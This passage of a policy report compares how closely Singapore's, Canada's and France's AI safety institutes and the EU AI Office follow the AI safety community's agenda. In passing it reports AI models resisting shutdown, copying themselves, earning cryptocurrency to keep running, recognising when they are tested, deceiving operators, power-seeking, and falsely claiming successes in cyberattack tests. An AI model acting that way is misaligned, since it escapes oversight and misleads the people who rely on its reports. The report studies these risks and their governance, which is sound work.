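| How people could lose control | By ceding it, or because AI undermines it | Adds the deliberate release of autonomous agents and a gradual shift of influence to AI |
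| How likely loss of control is | Describes wide disagreement and cites the extinction statement | Leaves out both passages |
| Dangerous capabilities | Separate section | Part of a section on system evaluations |
| Science of measurement | Separate section | No separate section |
| AI agents | Part of the general text | Also a companion report with ten principles for managing risk |

Societal resilience had been a short part of the chapter on control, but Casper and colleagues made it a separate area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The new area includes reporting incidents, repairing software quickly and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

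The loss-of-control section is more concrete than before. It cites experiments on precursors, such as whether a model can copy itself or resist being shut down. It stresses that these experiments measure separate abilities and do not show that current systems could escape control altogether. But it also describes agents that earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and reports a credible fear that some systems could become a "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

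The new edition no longer cites the extinction statement in this section, but it still seems to treat catastrophic risk as a serious concern. It warns that a major biological attack with AI's help may be possible "within months or years", and its new summary for policymakers is partly about loss of control. The summary calls for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI, and a way to alert outside authorities when a company uses a sufficiently powerful model internally.

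The same summary also gives more space to more immediate harms, including sexual images made without consent, child abuse material and chatbots that encourage vulnerable people in harmful beliefs. The agenda has broadened, and its tone has become more alarmed.

The companion report on agents connects the research agenda to Singapore's work with companies. Its principles include giving an agent only the permissions it needs, keeping records of what it does and making sure people can interrupt it. A bank needs these measures to stop an agent from paying the wrong customer, and researchers in the camp want them in case an agent works against its operator. Casper and colleagues justify the report mainly by needs like the bank's, arguing that doubts about agents' reliability and security are holding back adoption.

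### Host or partner?

Singapore may only be a neutral host for the camp. Davies (2025) reported in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that, after the first meeting, Tegmark said the Paris summit had left a false impression of disagreement about AI safety, and that the Singapore government had been "clever to say yes, there is an agreement". A small state on good terms with both Washington and Beijing gains prestige from hosting such a meeting, whatever its officials think about rogue AI.

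IMDA's account of the 2025 edition supports this reading. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by IMDA officials, presents the Consensus to readers in Southeast Asia as a way to build trust and speed up adoption. It summarises all three research areas but never mentions loss of control or extinction. Someone who read only this summary could think the Consensus was about product quality.

The other reading is that Singapore has adopted part of the camp's research agenda and describes it in terms of trust. The strongest evidence is the work its civil servants have done. Lee Wan Sie of IMDA helped coordinate the writing in 2025 and joined the steering committee in 2026. Four IMDA officials served in the secretariat of the second edition with staff from the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. If Singapore had wanted only prestige, it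 could have left the drafting to its guests, but IMDA shared it with the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development three years earlier.

Teo also mentioned loss of control in her *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), along with studies of AI agents that try to spread at the expense of safety. She asked researchers to make AI easier to control and welcomed funding offers for projects that the Consensus had prioritised. But she ordered her concerns differently than someone in the AI safety camp would have. She began with scams and fake content, then turned to cyberattacks, with loss of control as a possible further danger, followed by jobs and dependence on foreign AI companies. She also called safety part of Singapore's "value proposition" as an AI hub.

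In September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, Teo compared AI to civil aviation, which grew because thousands of rules made passengers willing to board. Lee reports that she wanted Singapore to build safeguards as it adopted AI, and that she cited AI Verify, the institute and the Consensus as parts of that effort. Later that month the foreign minister told the United Nations that countries needed common rules and testing standards, and perhaps a new international institution (CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026)).

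The second reading fits this record better. Singapore's government does more than act as a host, since it treats loss of control as a serious research problem and has spent officials' time on it. But it has its own reason for doing so: it expects people to stop using AI if nobody can control it, whereas the AI safety camp fears something worse than low adoption.

### The institute's own work

The Singapore AI Safety Institute itself has taken up little of the agenda. It lists two areas of technical testing. One is testing AI across languages and cultures, for which it has translated safety benchmarks with Japan's institute and checked with Canada's whether AI judges give consistent verdicts in different languages. The other is testing agents, including work with Korea on data leaks. It also studies AI's effects on society, such as emotional dependence on chatbots and people leaving their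 thinking to AI. None of the projects it describes measures whether a model can copy itself, deceive its overseers or help someone make a weapon.

Singapore's work on agents comes closest to the AI safety camp's concerns, since an agent that mishandles data has also exceeded what its user wanted. But the joint tests with Korea checked for careless errors in routine office tasks. Testing whether an agent would resist correction requires a different experiment, in which the agent has a goal and a person tries to stop it.

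There is less evidence about staff. A university centre for trust technologies hosts the institute, and civil servants make up its other half. The institute has made no prominent hire comparable to Geoffrey Irving in London. Only one contributor to the 2025 edition of the Consensus, Kwok Yan Lam, was listed under the institute's name, and nobody was in 2026. Most of the Singapore officials listed as contributors came from IMDA.

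The camp's local researchers work outside the institute. Four contributors to the 2026 edition came from the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a private organisation. Its founder, Miro Plueckebaum, argued in a newspaper article that September that countries could pace AI development. The Business Times' *Miro Plueckebaum* page describes Singapore's role in that effort as "convenor and testbed". The government works with the hub, which gives Singapore's officials regular contact with the camp. Teo said in May that the hub was helping IMDA and the UN Development Programme connect the exchange to UN talks on AI.

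The institute may test so little for catastrophic risk partly because it has limited access to models. In June 2026 IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft to explore ways to get access to frontier models for safety and security tests, including tests across languages. According to *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026), the agreement followed worldwide alarm over the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos. IMDA argued that trusted partners could strengthen their defences if they saw such models earlier.

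In October the digital ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic on technical exchanges to evaluate the company's models. Anthropic announced it at the opening of its Singapore office, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund is one of the company's large investors, so this partnership, like Japan's, is partly commercial. Koh (2026) reports in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* that the agreement gives Singapore no priority access to unreleased models. Lack of access cannot fully explain the institute's choice of tests, because it could run many tests of self-copying or sabotage on models that anyone can download.

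## How close is Canada's institute to the AI safety research community?

Canada's institute is closer to the AI safety camp than the institutes of Japan, Korea or Singapore because it funds research on keeping AI systems under human control, which Singapore's has mostly left to others. But the camp's ties are mainly with university scientists, above all Yoshua Bengio, and much less with the officials in Ottawa, who want safer AI largely so that more Canadians will use it.

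### A ministry office and two research streams

The innovation minister announced the institute on 12 November 2024 at the Montréal offices of Mila, the AI research institute that Bengio founded (Mila, 2024). The C$50 million promised that April was to cover the safety institute's first five years (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024).

The institute is an office in the industry ministry that coordinates policy and works with its counterparts abroad. Other organisations do the research in two streams, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. In one, the National Research Council, a federal laboratory, carries out 13 projects chosen by the government, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, making robots safe, the risks of autonomous agents, and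 benchmarks for AI models. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that funds scientists in many fields, runs the other, in which researchers propose the topics. This stream receives C$27 million, so academics have a say over more than half of the original budget.

The CIFAR programme's two directors are Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a health law scholar at Mila. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that in February 2025 they said they would fund work on known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, loss of privacy and discrimination, before work on the longer-term possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. Most people in the AI safety camp would have put the threat to humanity's survival first.

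Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the ministry, uses similar wording. On the institute's web page, it names impersonation and fraud first, then systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". Loss of control is therefore part of the institute's purpose, as it is for Korea's institute, but the page does not rank it above fraud. Tech Policy Press' *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* had already questioned whether the institute would prioritize the gravest risks of future systems.

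### What the grants pay for

CIFAR announced 24 projects in four rounds between June 2025 and March 2026:

- ten one-year "Catalyst" grants of C$100,000 each, described in Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*
- two "Solution Networks" with C$700,000 each over two years, described in Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks*
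- four alignment projects with C$165,000 each for a year, described in Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*
- eight more Catalyst projects, which share just over C$1 million, described in Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*

The table sorts them by the main problem each one addresses. The last column leaves out the final eight, for which CIFAR gave only a total.

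| Main problem | Projects | Examples | Money for the first 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control of AI systems | 8 | A monitor for AI agents; corrective training for deceptive models | C$960,000 |
| Misinformation, fake content and persuasion | 7 | Foreign interference; fake evidence in court; chatbots that sway voters | C$900,000 |
| Reliability, security and privacy | 6 | Automated chemistry laboratories; coding assistants; models that memorise personal data | C$500,000 |
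| Fairness and rights | 3 | Bias against speakers of Nigerian Pidgin; Indigenous governance of AI | C$700,000 |
| Weapons and large cyberattacks | 0 | None | None |

Alignment has the most funding, but only by a small margin. If the last eight projects split their money evenly, misinformation would overtake it, because four of them deal with misinformation or persuasion and only one deals with alignment.

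The count in the alignment row is also generous, since only about half of its eight projects are directly about AI systems that might deceive their operators or escape their control. Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta wants to find out whether further training can reliably correct a model that has become deceptive after its release, or whether developers need more basic safeguards. Bei Jiang, at the same university, is working on failures so rare that ordinary testing would never reveal them. Even a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations can happen many times when hundreds of millions of people use the model. Of the other projects, one uses voting theory to fit models to the preferences of a divided public, and another generates simulated physics data for studying how models learn.

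None of the 24 projects measures whether a model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The one on chemistry is about accidents in laboratories that run themselves, and its design is based partly on aircraft black box recorders. Universities are poorly suited to weapons research, and the National Research Council or the security services may do some of it without publishing it. Still, Canada's institute has published no such tests, whereas the British institute made them one of its first tasks.

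A project's subject can also be a poor guide to which community its researchers belong to. One misinformation project in the last round of grants, on whether AI can correct people's false beliefs, includes a researcher from FAR.AI, a nonprofit in the safety camp, and another from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

### Bengio and the report he chairs

Bengio is involved in almost all of the institute's links to the camp. He welcomed the institute in the government's launch announcement and called for "robust safety guarantees" for frontier models. He received one of the first ten grants, to develop a way of checking the hidden reasons behind a model's answers, which could serve as a guardrail for agents. His report on AI safety was to be the "initial roadmap" for the research programme's priorities, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI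 Safety Institute* (2024).

The British government, not Canada's, commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the UK institute provides its secretariat. More than 100 independent experts write the report, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. A panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations comments on the technical content, but neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy.

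In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio (2026) and the other contributors group the risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. They report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the developers could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. They judge that current systems lack the abilities to cause a loss of control but are getting better at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, they report. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the contributors favour several layers of protection, including capability evaluations and incident reporting.

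A programme that follows this report doesn't automatically adopt the camp's ranking of risks, because the report covers a wide range of risks and leaves readers to choose among them. The 2025 edition, which guided the first grants, also dealt with misinformation, privacy and environmental damage. Papernot and Régis chose the middle of that range, leaving existential risk for later and ruling out research on AI's environmental effects.

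Bengio's own priorities are clearer. In July 2026, as co-chair of a UN scientific panel, he warned that science cannot guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### Canada's share of the Alignment Project

In July 2025 the Canadian institute promised C$1 million to the Alignment Project, the UK institute's international fund for alignment research. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* puts the fund's initial size at C$29 million, so Canada's share is about 3%. Other backers included Amazon Web Services and the Safe AI Fund, a venture capital firm. The fund offers researchers grants, computing power and introductions to investors. Bengio sits on its advisory board.

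Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that the fund has since grown to over £27 million for projects in eight countries, after OpenAI added about £5.6 million and Microsoft added a further sum. The British institute planned a second round of grants for later in 2026. Canada's money goes through CIFAR to researchers in Canada. The four alignment projects of February 2026 cost C$660,000 in their first year, and CIFAR may extend them for a second year.

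The Canadian institute's funding for alignment research is the closest it has come to the camp's work. Alignment is the camp's own subject, and committing money is stronger evidence of shared interest than signing a joint statement. But the commitment was easy to make, because Britain had designed the programme, the two countries had been partners on AI safety since May 2024, and the sum was 2% of the institute's budget. The money also didn't necessarily go to people from the camp. The physicist who simulates particle data, for example, may just be applying an existing skill to a new problem.

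### Safety under a minister for adoption

Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon, took office in May 2025 with a different priority. BetaKit reports that he called AI's rapid growth a "crisis moment" for Canada, urged companies to adopt it faster and promised regulation that would be "light, tight, [and] right". He also declined to revive an AI bill that had died in Parliament in January 2025.

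*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada in June 2026, aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Trust is its "north star" because, as in Japan and Singapore, the government wants more people to use AI. The strategy notes that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and it treats low trust, along with poor knowledge of AI, as a main obstacle to adoption, whereas the AI safety camp would first want to know whether those Canadians are right.

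Even so, the government used the strategy to promise the institute another C$50 million, as much as its original five-year budget, to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate AI models openly. That is about 2% of the total reported in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026). *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses. The strategy also sets aside C$50 million to help artists and other creators use AI. The turn to adoption has therefore not deprived the institute of money, though it has given ministers a reason to fund it that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

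In autumn 2026 the government's language became more urgent. On 21 September the prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations. The next day Canada and 19 other countries asked for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected regulation (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Canada also joined the Paris Call in November. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that it did so amid growing alarm about rogue agents that had tried to hack companies and governments. On 3 December Solomon told reporters that the world needed an AI safety board very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

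These are the government's positions, and the institute's part in forming them is unclear. The institute does have a definite role in the 13 October agreement with Britain, described in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The two countries' institutes will regularly compare what they know about frontier models, new risks and evaluation methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Sensitive reports can pass through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes both countries. This would help with the weapons research that CIFAR's grants leave out.

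### The institute or its scientists?

The government's largest known investment in the camp's kind of work is outside the institute. In September Solomon said that Canada was putting C$150 million into Bengio's efforts to build safer AI, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*, which is three times the new money for the institute. Bengio would still have this money, Mila and the chair of the international report if the institute closed. But the institute would have little connection to the camp if he and a handful of alignment researchers left the country, though it would keep its office, the National Research Council's projects and most of its grants.

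CIFAR's programme is formally part of Canada's institute, which is why Canada scores higher than Singapore, whose local safety researchers work outside its institute. But the programme's scientists stay in their universities and work on grants that mostly last a year. They can publish a worrying result, but they don't run the government's tests. The British institute hired people from the AI safety camp as staff, and they decide which models to test and what to test them for.

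The office's own choices suggest a weaker connection to the AI safety community. It co-leads the Network's work on AI-generated content with Australia, and it has helped to test models in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. It has an agreement on research and testing with Cohere, a Canadian AI company that the government has also enlisted to bring AI into its own operations. This work suits a ministry that wants trusted AI and a strong domestic industry, and officials could do it without being worried about losing control of AI.

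Some of the scientists around the Canadian institute identify with the AI safety camp, but the institute itself only partly shares their priorities. The October agreement could change that more than another round of grants would, because a Canadian official who spent a year with the evaluators in London would bring back their methods and perhaps their reasons for using them.

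## Why did France build an institute for evaluation and security?

France's institute has fewer ties to the AI safety camp than Canada's, yet it tests whether models help with biological and chemical weapons, which Canada's research grants leave out. It does this testing largely because a defence office helps to steer it. The French government also wanted people to trust AI enough to use it, and in early 2025 it was about to host a world summit on AI.

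### Four bodies and no legal existence

The institute's full name is the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, or INESIA. The government launched it on 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit opened in Paris. According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), its mission was to bring together the country's existing specialists. It has four members:

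- ANSSI, the state's cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a group of experts at the economy ministry who help the state regulate digital services

Two of INESIA's four members, Inria and LNE, agreed on a joint evaluation programme in May 2024. All four had worked on evaluation for over a year before the launch, so INESIA mostly gave a name and common leadership to work already under way. Some of that work is much older than the current concern about frontier models. LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations over 15 years, covering systems that process language and images or control robots.

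Two offices steer the institute. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works to counter threats, assists the prime minister on defence and is the cybersecurity agency's parent body (ANSSI, 2023). The other office is the economy ministry's directorate for business (DGE), whose job is to help companies grow.

INESIA has no legal personality, according to *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, Inria's interview with two of its researchers. It therefore can't sign a contract, employ anyone or own a computer. Its researchers remain employees of its members, and a developer that wanted to lend it an unreleased model would have to make the agreement with one of those members or with the state. Funding also goes to the members. In September 2026 Inria launched its own research programme on evaluating the security and reliability of AI, with €13.5 million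 from the state's France 2030 investment plan, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026).

This arrangement let the government start quickly with experts it already employed, including ANSSI staff used to handling secrets. The government could close the institute just as easily. If it did, ANSSI would probably keep testing whether AI can hack computers, because defending them is its job. Research on AI that escapes human control does not fit as clearly into the work of any of the four members.

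### What the institute tests

INESIA presented its work at a one-day scientific event on 7 December 2026. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes four lines of work.

| Line of work | What the institute measures |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | How far AI models can contribute to an attack on an information system |
| AI agents | The same, in identical words |
| CBRN hazards and explosives | The sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry that models share |
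| Manipulation of information | Where models stand on competing narratives in public debate |

The repeated description may be a copying error. If it is accurate, the institute treats agents mainly as tools for hackers. ANSSI also writes that INESIA studies how advanced AI behaves and tries to limit large-scale risks. That could include research on loss of control, but none of the four lines is explicitly about it. None is about discrimination or privacy either, although those subjects make up much of the Japanese and Singaporean institutes' work.

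All four lines of work are meant to adapt the state's response to AI's risks for national security. The work on public debate, for example, helps officials detect foreign propaganda. The institute also supports enforcement of the EU's AI Act.

ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on cybersecurity the same day. Boero (2026), in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*, reports that in one experiment AI models took control of the ventilation fans in a replica of a road tunnel. Other experiments dealt with flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and with a forged signature. The results were mixed, and the models still claimed successes they had not achieved. This is reassuring about their skill as attackers, but it also makes them unreliable as defenders, a use ANSSI considers promising. A researcher from the camp would also want to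 know whether anything inside the model indicates that such a claim is false.

For 2027, the institute plans to improve evaluation methods, cooperate more closely with the Network on technical work, and develop "sovereign" skills in adversarial testing, meaning skills that France controls itself. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presents this ambition as an attempt to gain influence through expertise in security, because France is far behind the United States and China in building models.

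### "Sécurité" and safety

The French word *sécurité* covers both "safety" and "security". Road safety is *sécurité routière*, and the Canadian institute also uses *sécurité* in its French name. Nuclear engineers use another word, *sûreté*, for the prevention of accidents, but CeSIA, a French nonprofit in the AI safety camp, also has *sécurité* in its name. INESIA's name therefore doesn't prove that its founders had threats like espionage and hacking in mind.

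Officials' use of the word is better evidence. ANSSI (2025) drew lessons from a crisis exercise held around the Paris summit. It organised its recommendations under governance, protection and defence, and advised readers to secure the core of AI systems and prepare to defend them. In that document AI is the target of attack. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, discussed AI and cyber threats together before parliament's defence committee, in a hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale. In October 2026 President Emmanuel Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, took this as a sign that AI now ranked with nuclear weapons and space.

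*Sécurité* in this sense means protection against an adversary, such as a foreign state, a terrorist or a criminal. The camp's "safety" also covers harm that a system causes when nobody has attacked it or told it to do harm. Both meanings cover bioweapons and cyberattacks, so a defence official and a member of the camp could design the same test for those risks. Only the camp's meaning covers loss of control, where a defence official has no enemy to identify or deter.

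French ministers also used the institute to promote trust. At the launch, Chappaz said it would help everyone "use AI in confidence", according to indiplomacy. LNE describes public trust as fundamental to the spread of AI. A 2025 government dossier, *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle*, presents the institute as part of "taming" AI, alongside public discussions in "AI cafés" and a role for trade unions. It also calls INESIA a first in Europe, although the British institute was more than a year older.

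France justified its institute by national defence and public confidence, and neither justification came from the AI safety camp. Two weeks later, Britain also put "security" into its institute's name, but that institute already employed researchers from the camp.

### Resistance to duties for foundation models

The negotiations over the AI Act had shown how France weighed safety against industry. By autumn 2023 the European Parliament wanted binding duties for the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. That November, within weeks of the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing such duties. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would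 publish information about their models and at first face no penalties.

The three governments argued that a model does no harm until someone applies it, and that heavy obligations would cost a young European company relatively more than a large American one. Mistral AI, founded in Paris that spring, was such a company. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, campaigned publicly against strict rules. His role led critics to suspect that France was protecting Mistral.

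The argument about uses works well for a hiring tool, since the employer can check how it treats applicants, but not for the camp's main concerns. A firm that builds a travel assistant on someone else's model can't find out whether the model would help make a virus, and couldn't remove that ability if it did. Only the developer can do both. With open models, which Mistral was known for releasing, there may be no company to hold responsible where the model is used.

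France only partly succeeded in softening the act, which still places duties on the developers of the most powerful models. After the deal in December 2023, Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France gave up its remaining objections in early February 2024, and INESIA now helps to enforce the act.

Governments had agreed at Bletchley to research and testing but not to binding rules, so all of this was consistent with their promises. But it shows that a government can accept the camp's description of a risk while committing itself to very little.

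### The Paris summit changes the subject

The British had called their meeting an AI Safety Summit. Macron held an AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, which he co-chaired with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Its five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety came under trust, and the envoy for that theme was Guillaume Poupard, a former head of ANSSI. Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France. The summit also launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects, with an initial $400 million. The first International AI Safety Report had come out less than two weeks before the summit but did not set the agenda.

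About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It covered access for poorer countries, jobs, the environment and market concentration. It praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but the risk it singled out there was to the integrity of information. France had moved the agenda towards business and also towards subjects that the AI ethics camp had long wanted governments to discuss.

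The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Some observers suspected that Britain was following the US, which the British government denied. Its stated objection is at least consistent with its decision three days later to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

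Members of the camp also thought the summit had neglected the gravest risks. Bengio said it had missed the chance to take them seriously, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it a "missed opportunity".

The French choice has a reasonable defence. Most of the countries at the Paris summit have no frontier developer and no influence over one, and they had more to gain from discussing access and jobs than from another discussion of models built in California. But the summits were the only regular occasion on which heads of government discussed catastrophic risk from AI together, and in Paris they largely stopped doing so.

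### The Paris Call of November 2026

Twenty-one months later, Macron convened another meeting, this time about the dangers of frontier models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that around 50 people took part on 9 November 2026, at the Élysée Palace or by video, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. They agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

Its signatories make three commitments. The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, focusing on cyber and CBRN misuse and on "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They also agree to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format.

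In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use. They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which removes the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. The third commitment is to share information about serious incidents, including "AI control incidents", and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

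The list of signatories to the Paris declaration changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI.

| | Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
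|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Access, innovation, work and sustainability | Evaluation, accountability and incident reports for frontier models |
| Loss of control | Not a theme | Named as a focus |
| Governments | About 60 | 9 on the Dutch list |
| Companies | None | 9 or 10, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral |
| United Kingdom | Declined | Signed |
| United States | Declined | Did not sign, though the treasury secretary took part |
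| China | Signed | Did not sign |

The new text is much closer to the camp's concerns, but far fewer countries support it. Google and Meta did not sign either. Without them and the two leading AI powers, the common framework would not cover many of the models it is meant for.

The Call also sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, such as a level of skill in bioweapons at which every developer must stop. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards, but each country's authorities choose the standards. BetaKit adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc. Other organisations close to the camp still supported it, including LawZero, which Bengio founded, and the French nonprofit SaferAI.

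The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) could be read as more of the language of adoption. It gives its ambition as laying "the necessary foundations for safe adoption", and calls AI an unprecedented driver of progress before mentioning any risk. The French version, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), has only *sécurité* in its title where the English has "safety and security". But its first sentence promises AI that is both *sûre* (safe) and *sécurisée* (secure), so the drafters could make the distinction in French when they wanted to.

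The specific promises are stronger evidence than the preamble. A government that cared only about adoption would have little reason to ask for a way to shut down a model during training, when the model has no customers. Misalignment and control incidents are also characteristic concerns of the AI safety camp, and they fall outside the older French idea of *sécurité* because they can happen without an adversary. The Call returns to frontier risk, but its commitments are voluntary, which is consistent with France's position in 2023.

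It is harder to tell how much has changed. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that on 21 September 2026, seven weeks before the meeting, France did not join an appeal by leaders of more than 20 countries for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. The appeal seems to be the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Canada's prime minister signed that day and which the Paris Call cites as groundwork. France may have objected to the wording or preferred to lead an initiative of its own. INESIA's plans for 2027, announced four weeks after the Paris Call, include following up the diagnosis of AI incidents but do not mention loss of control.

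## Does the EU AI Office put the camp's priorities into law?

The French institute helps to enforce the EU's AI Act, but authority over the most capable models belongs to the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office is the only body in this comparison that can investigate a developer and, through the Commission, fine it or have its model withdrawn. The Office's rules for frontier models, which members of the AI safety camp helped to write, give weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as much prominence as the camp would. But these rules are a small part of the Office's work, and the text that covers loss of control most fully is a voluntary code.

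### A regulator with a safety unit

The European Commission (2024) set up the Office inside its digital policy department, so it is not an independent agency. Kroet (2024) reported that the Office grew out of an existing AI unit and that Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997, would lead it. A developer that refuses the Commission access to a model risks a fine, but it can turn away the British or Korean institute without breaking a law.

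The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* describes the Office's purpose as supporting the development and adoption of trustworthy AI while protecting people against risks. This is general enough that the Japanese or Canadian government could have written it. One of the Office's six units is for AI safety, and the others cover regulation and compliance, innovation and policy, robotics research, "societal good", and health.

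Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that more than 40 worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That leaves about 100 people for the other five units, the advisers and the management.

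The safety unit's first member came from the camp. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names him as Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND who had written with Yoshua Bengio about extreme risks from AI. But security specialists now seem to outnumber people with that background, as in London.

### How a model comes to pose "systemic risk"

The act's strictest rules for AI models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models, which affects the EU market significantly and can spread at scale. The effect may come from the model's wide reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Classification works as follows:

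1. The provider establishes that its model is general-purpose, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.
2. The provider adds up the computing power used in training. Above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the act presumes that the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it therefore poses systemic risk.
3. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The duty can therefore begin before training ends.
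4. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can accept or reject the argument.
5. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It weighs factors such as the model's size, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it.

The threshold is a tenth of the one in Korea's law and low enough to cover models already on sale in 2025. The Code's drafters give OpenAI's o3 as an example in a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

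Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider whose model poses systemic risks must also evaluate the model, including by red teaming, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft.

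These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from the scientific panel in the meantime. The Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, two months before it could enforce the duties.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

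The act largely leaves it to a code of practice to explain how providers can meet these duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has three chapters. According to the law firm AKD's guide, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only those whose models pose systemic risk.

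According to CSET's summary, that chapter requires providers to always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code lists causes of loss of control that the camp has studied for years, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model's resistance to changes in its goals.

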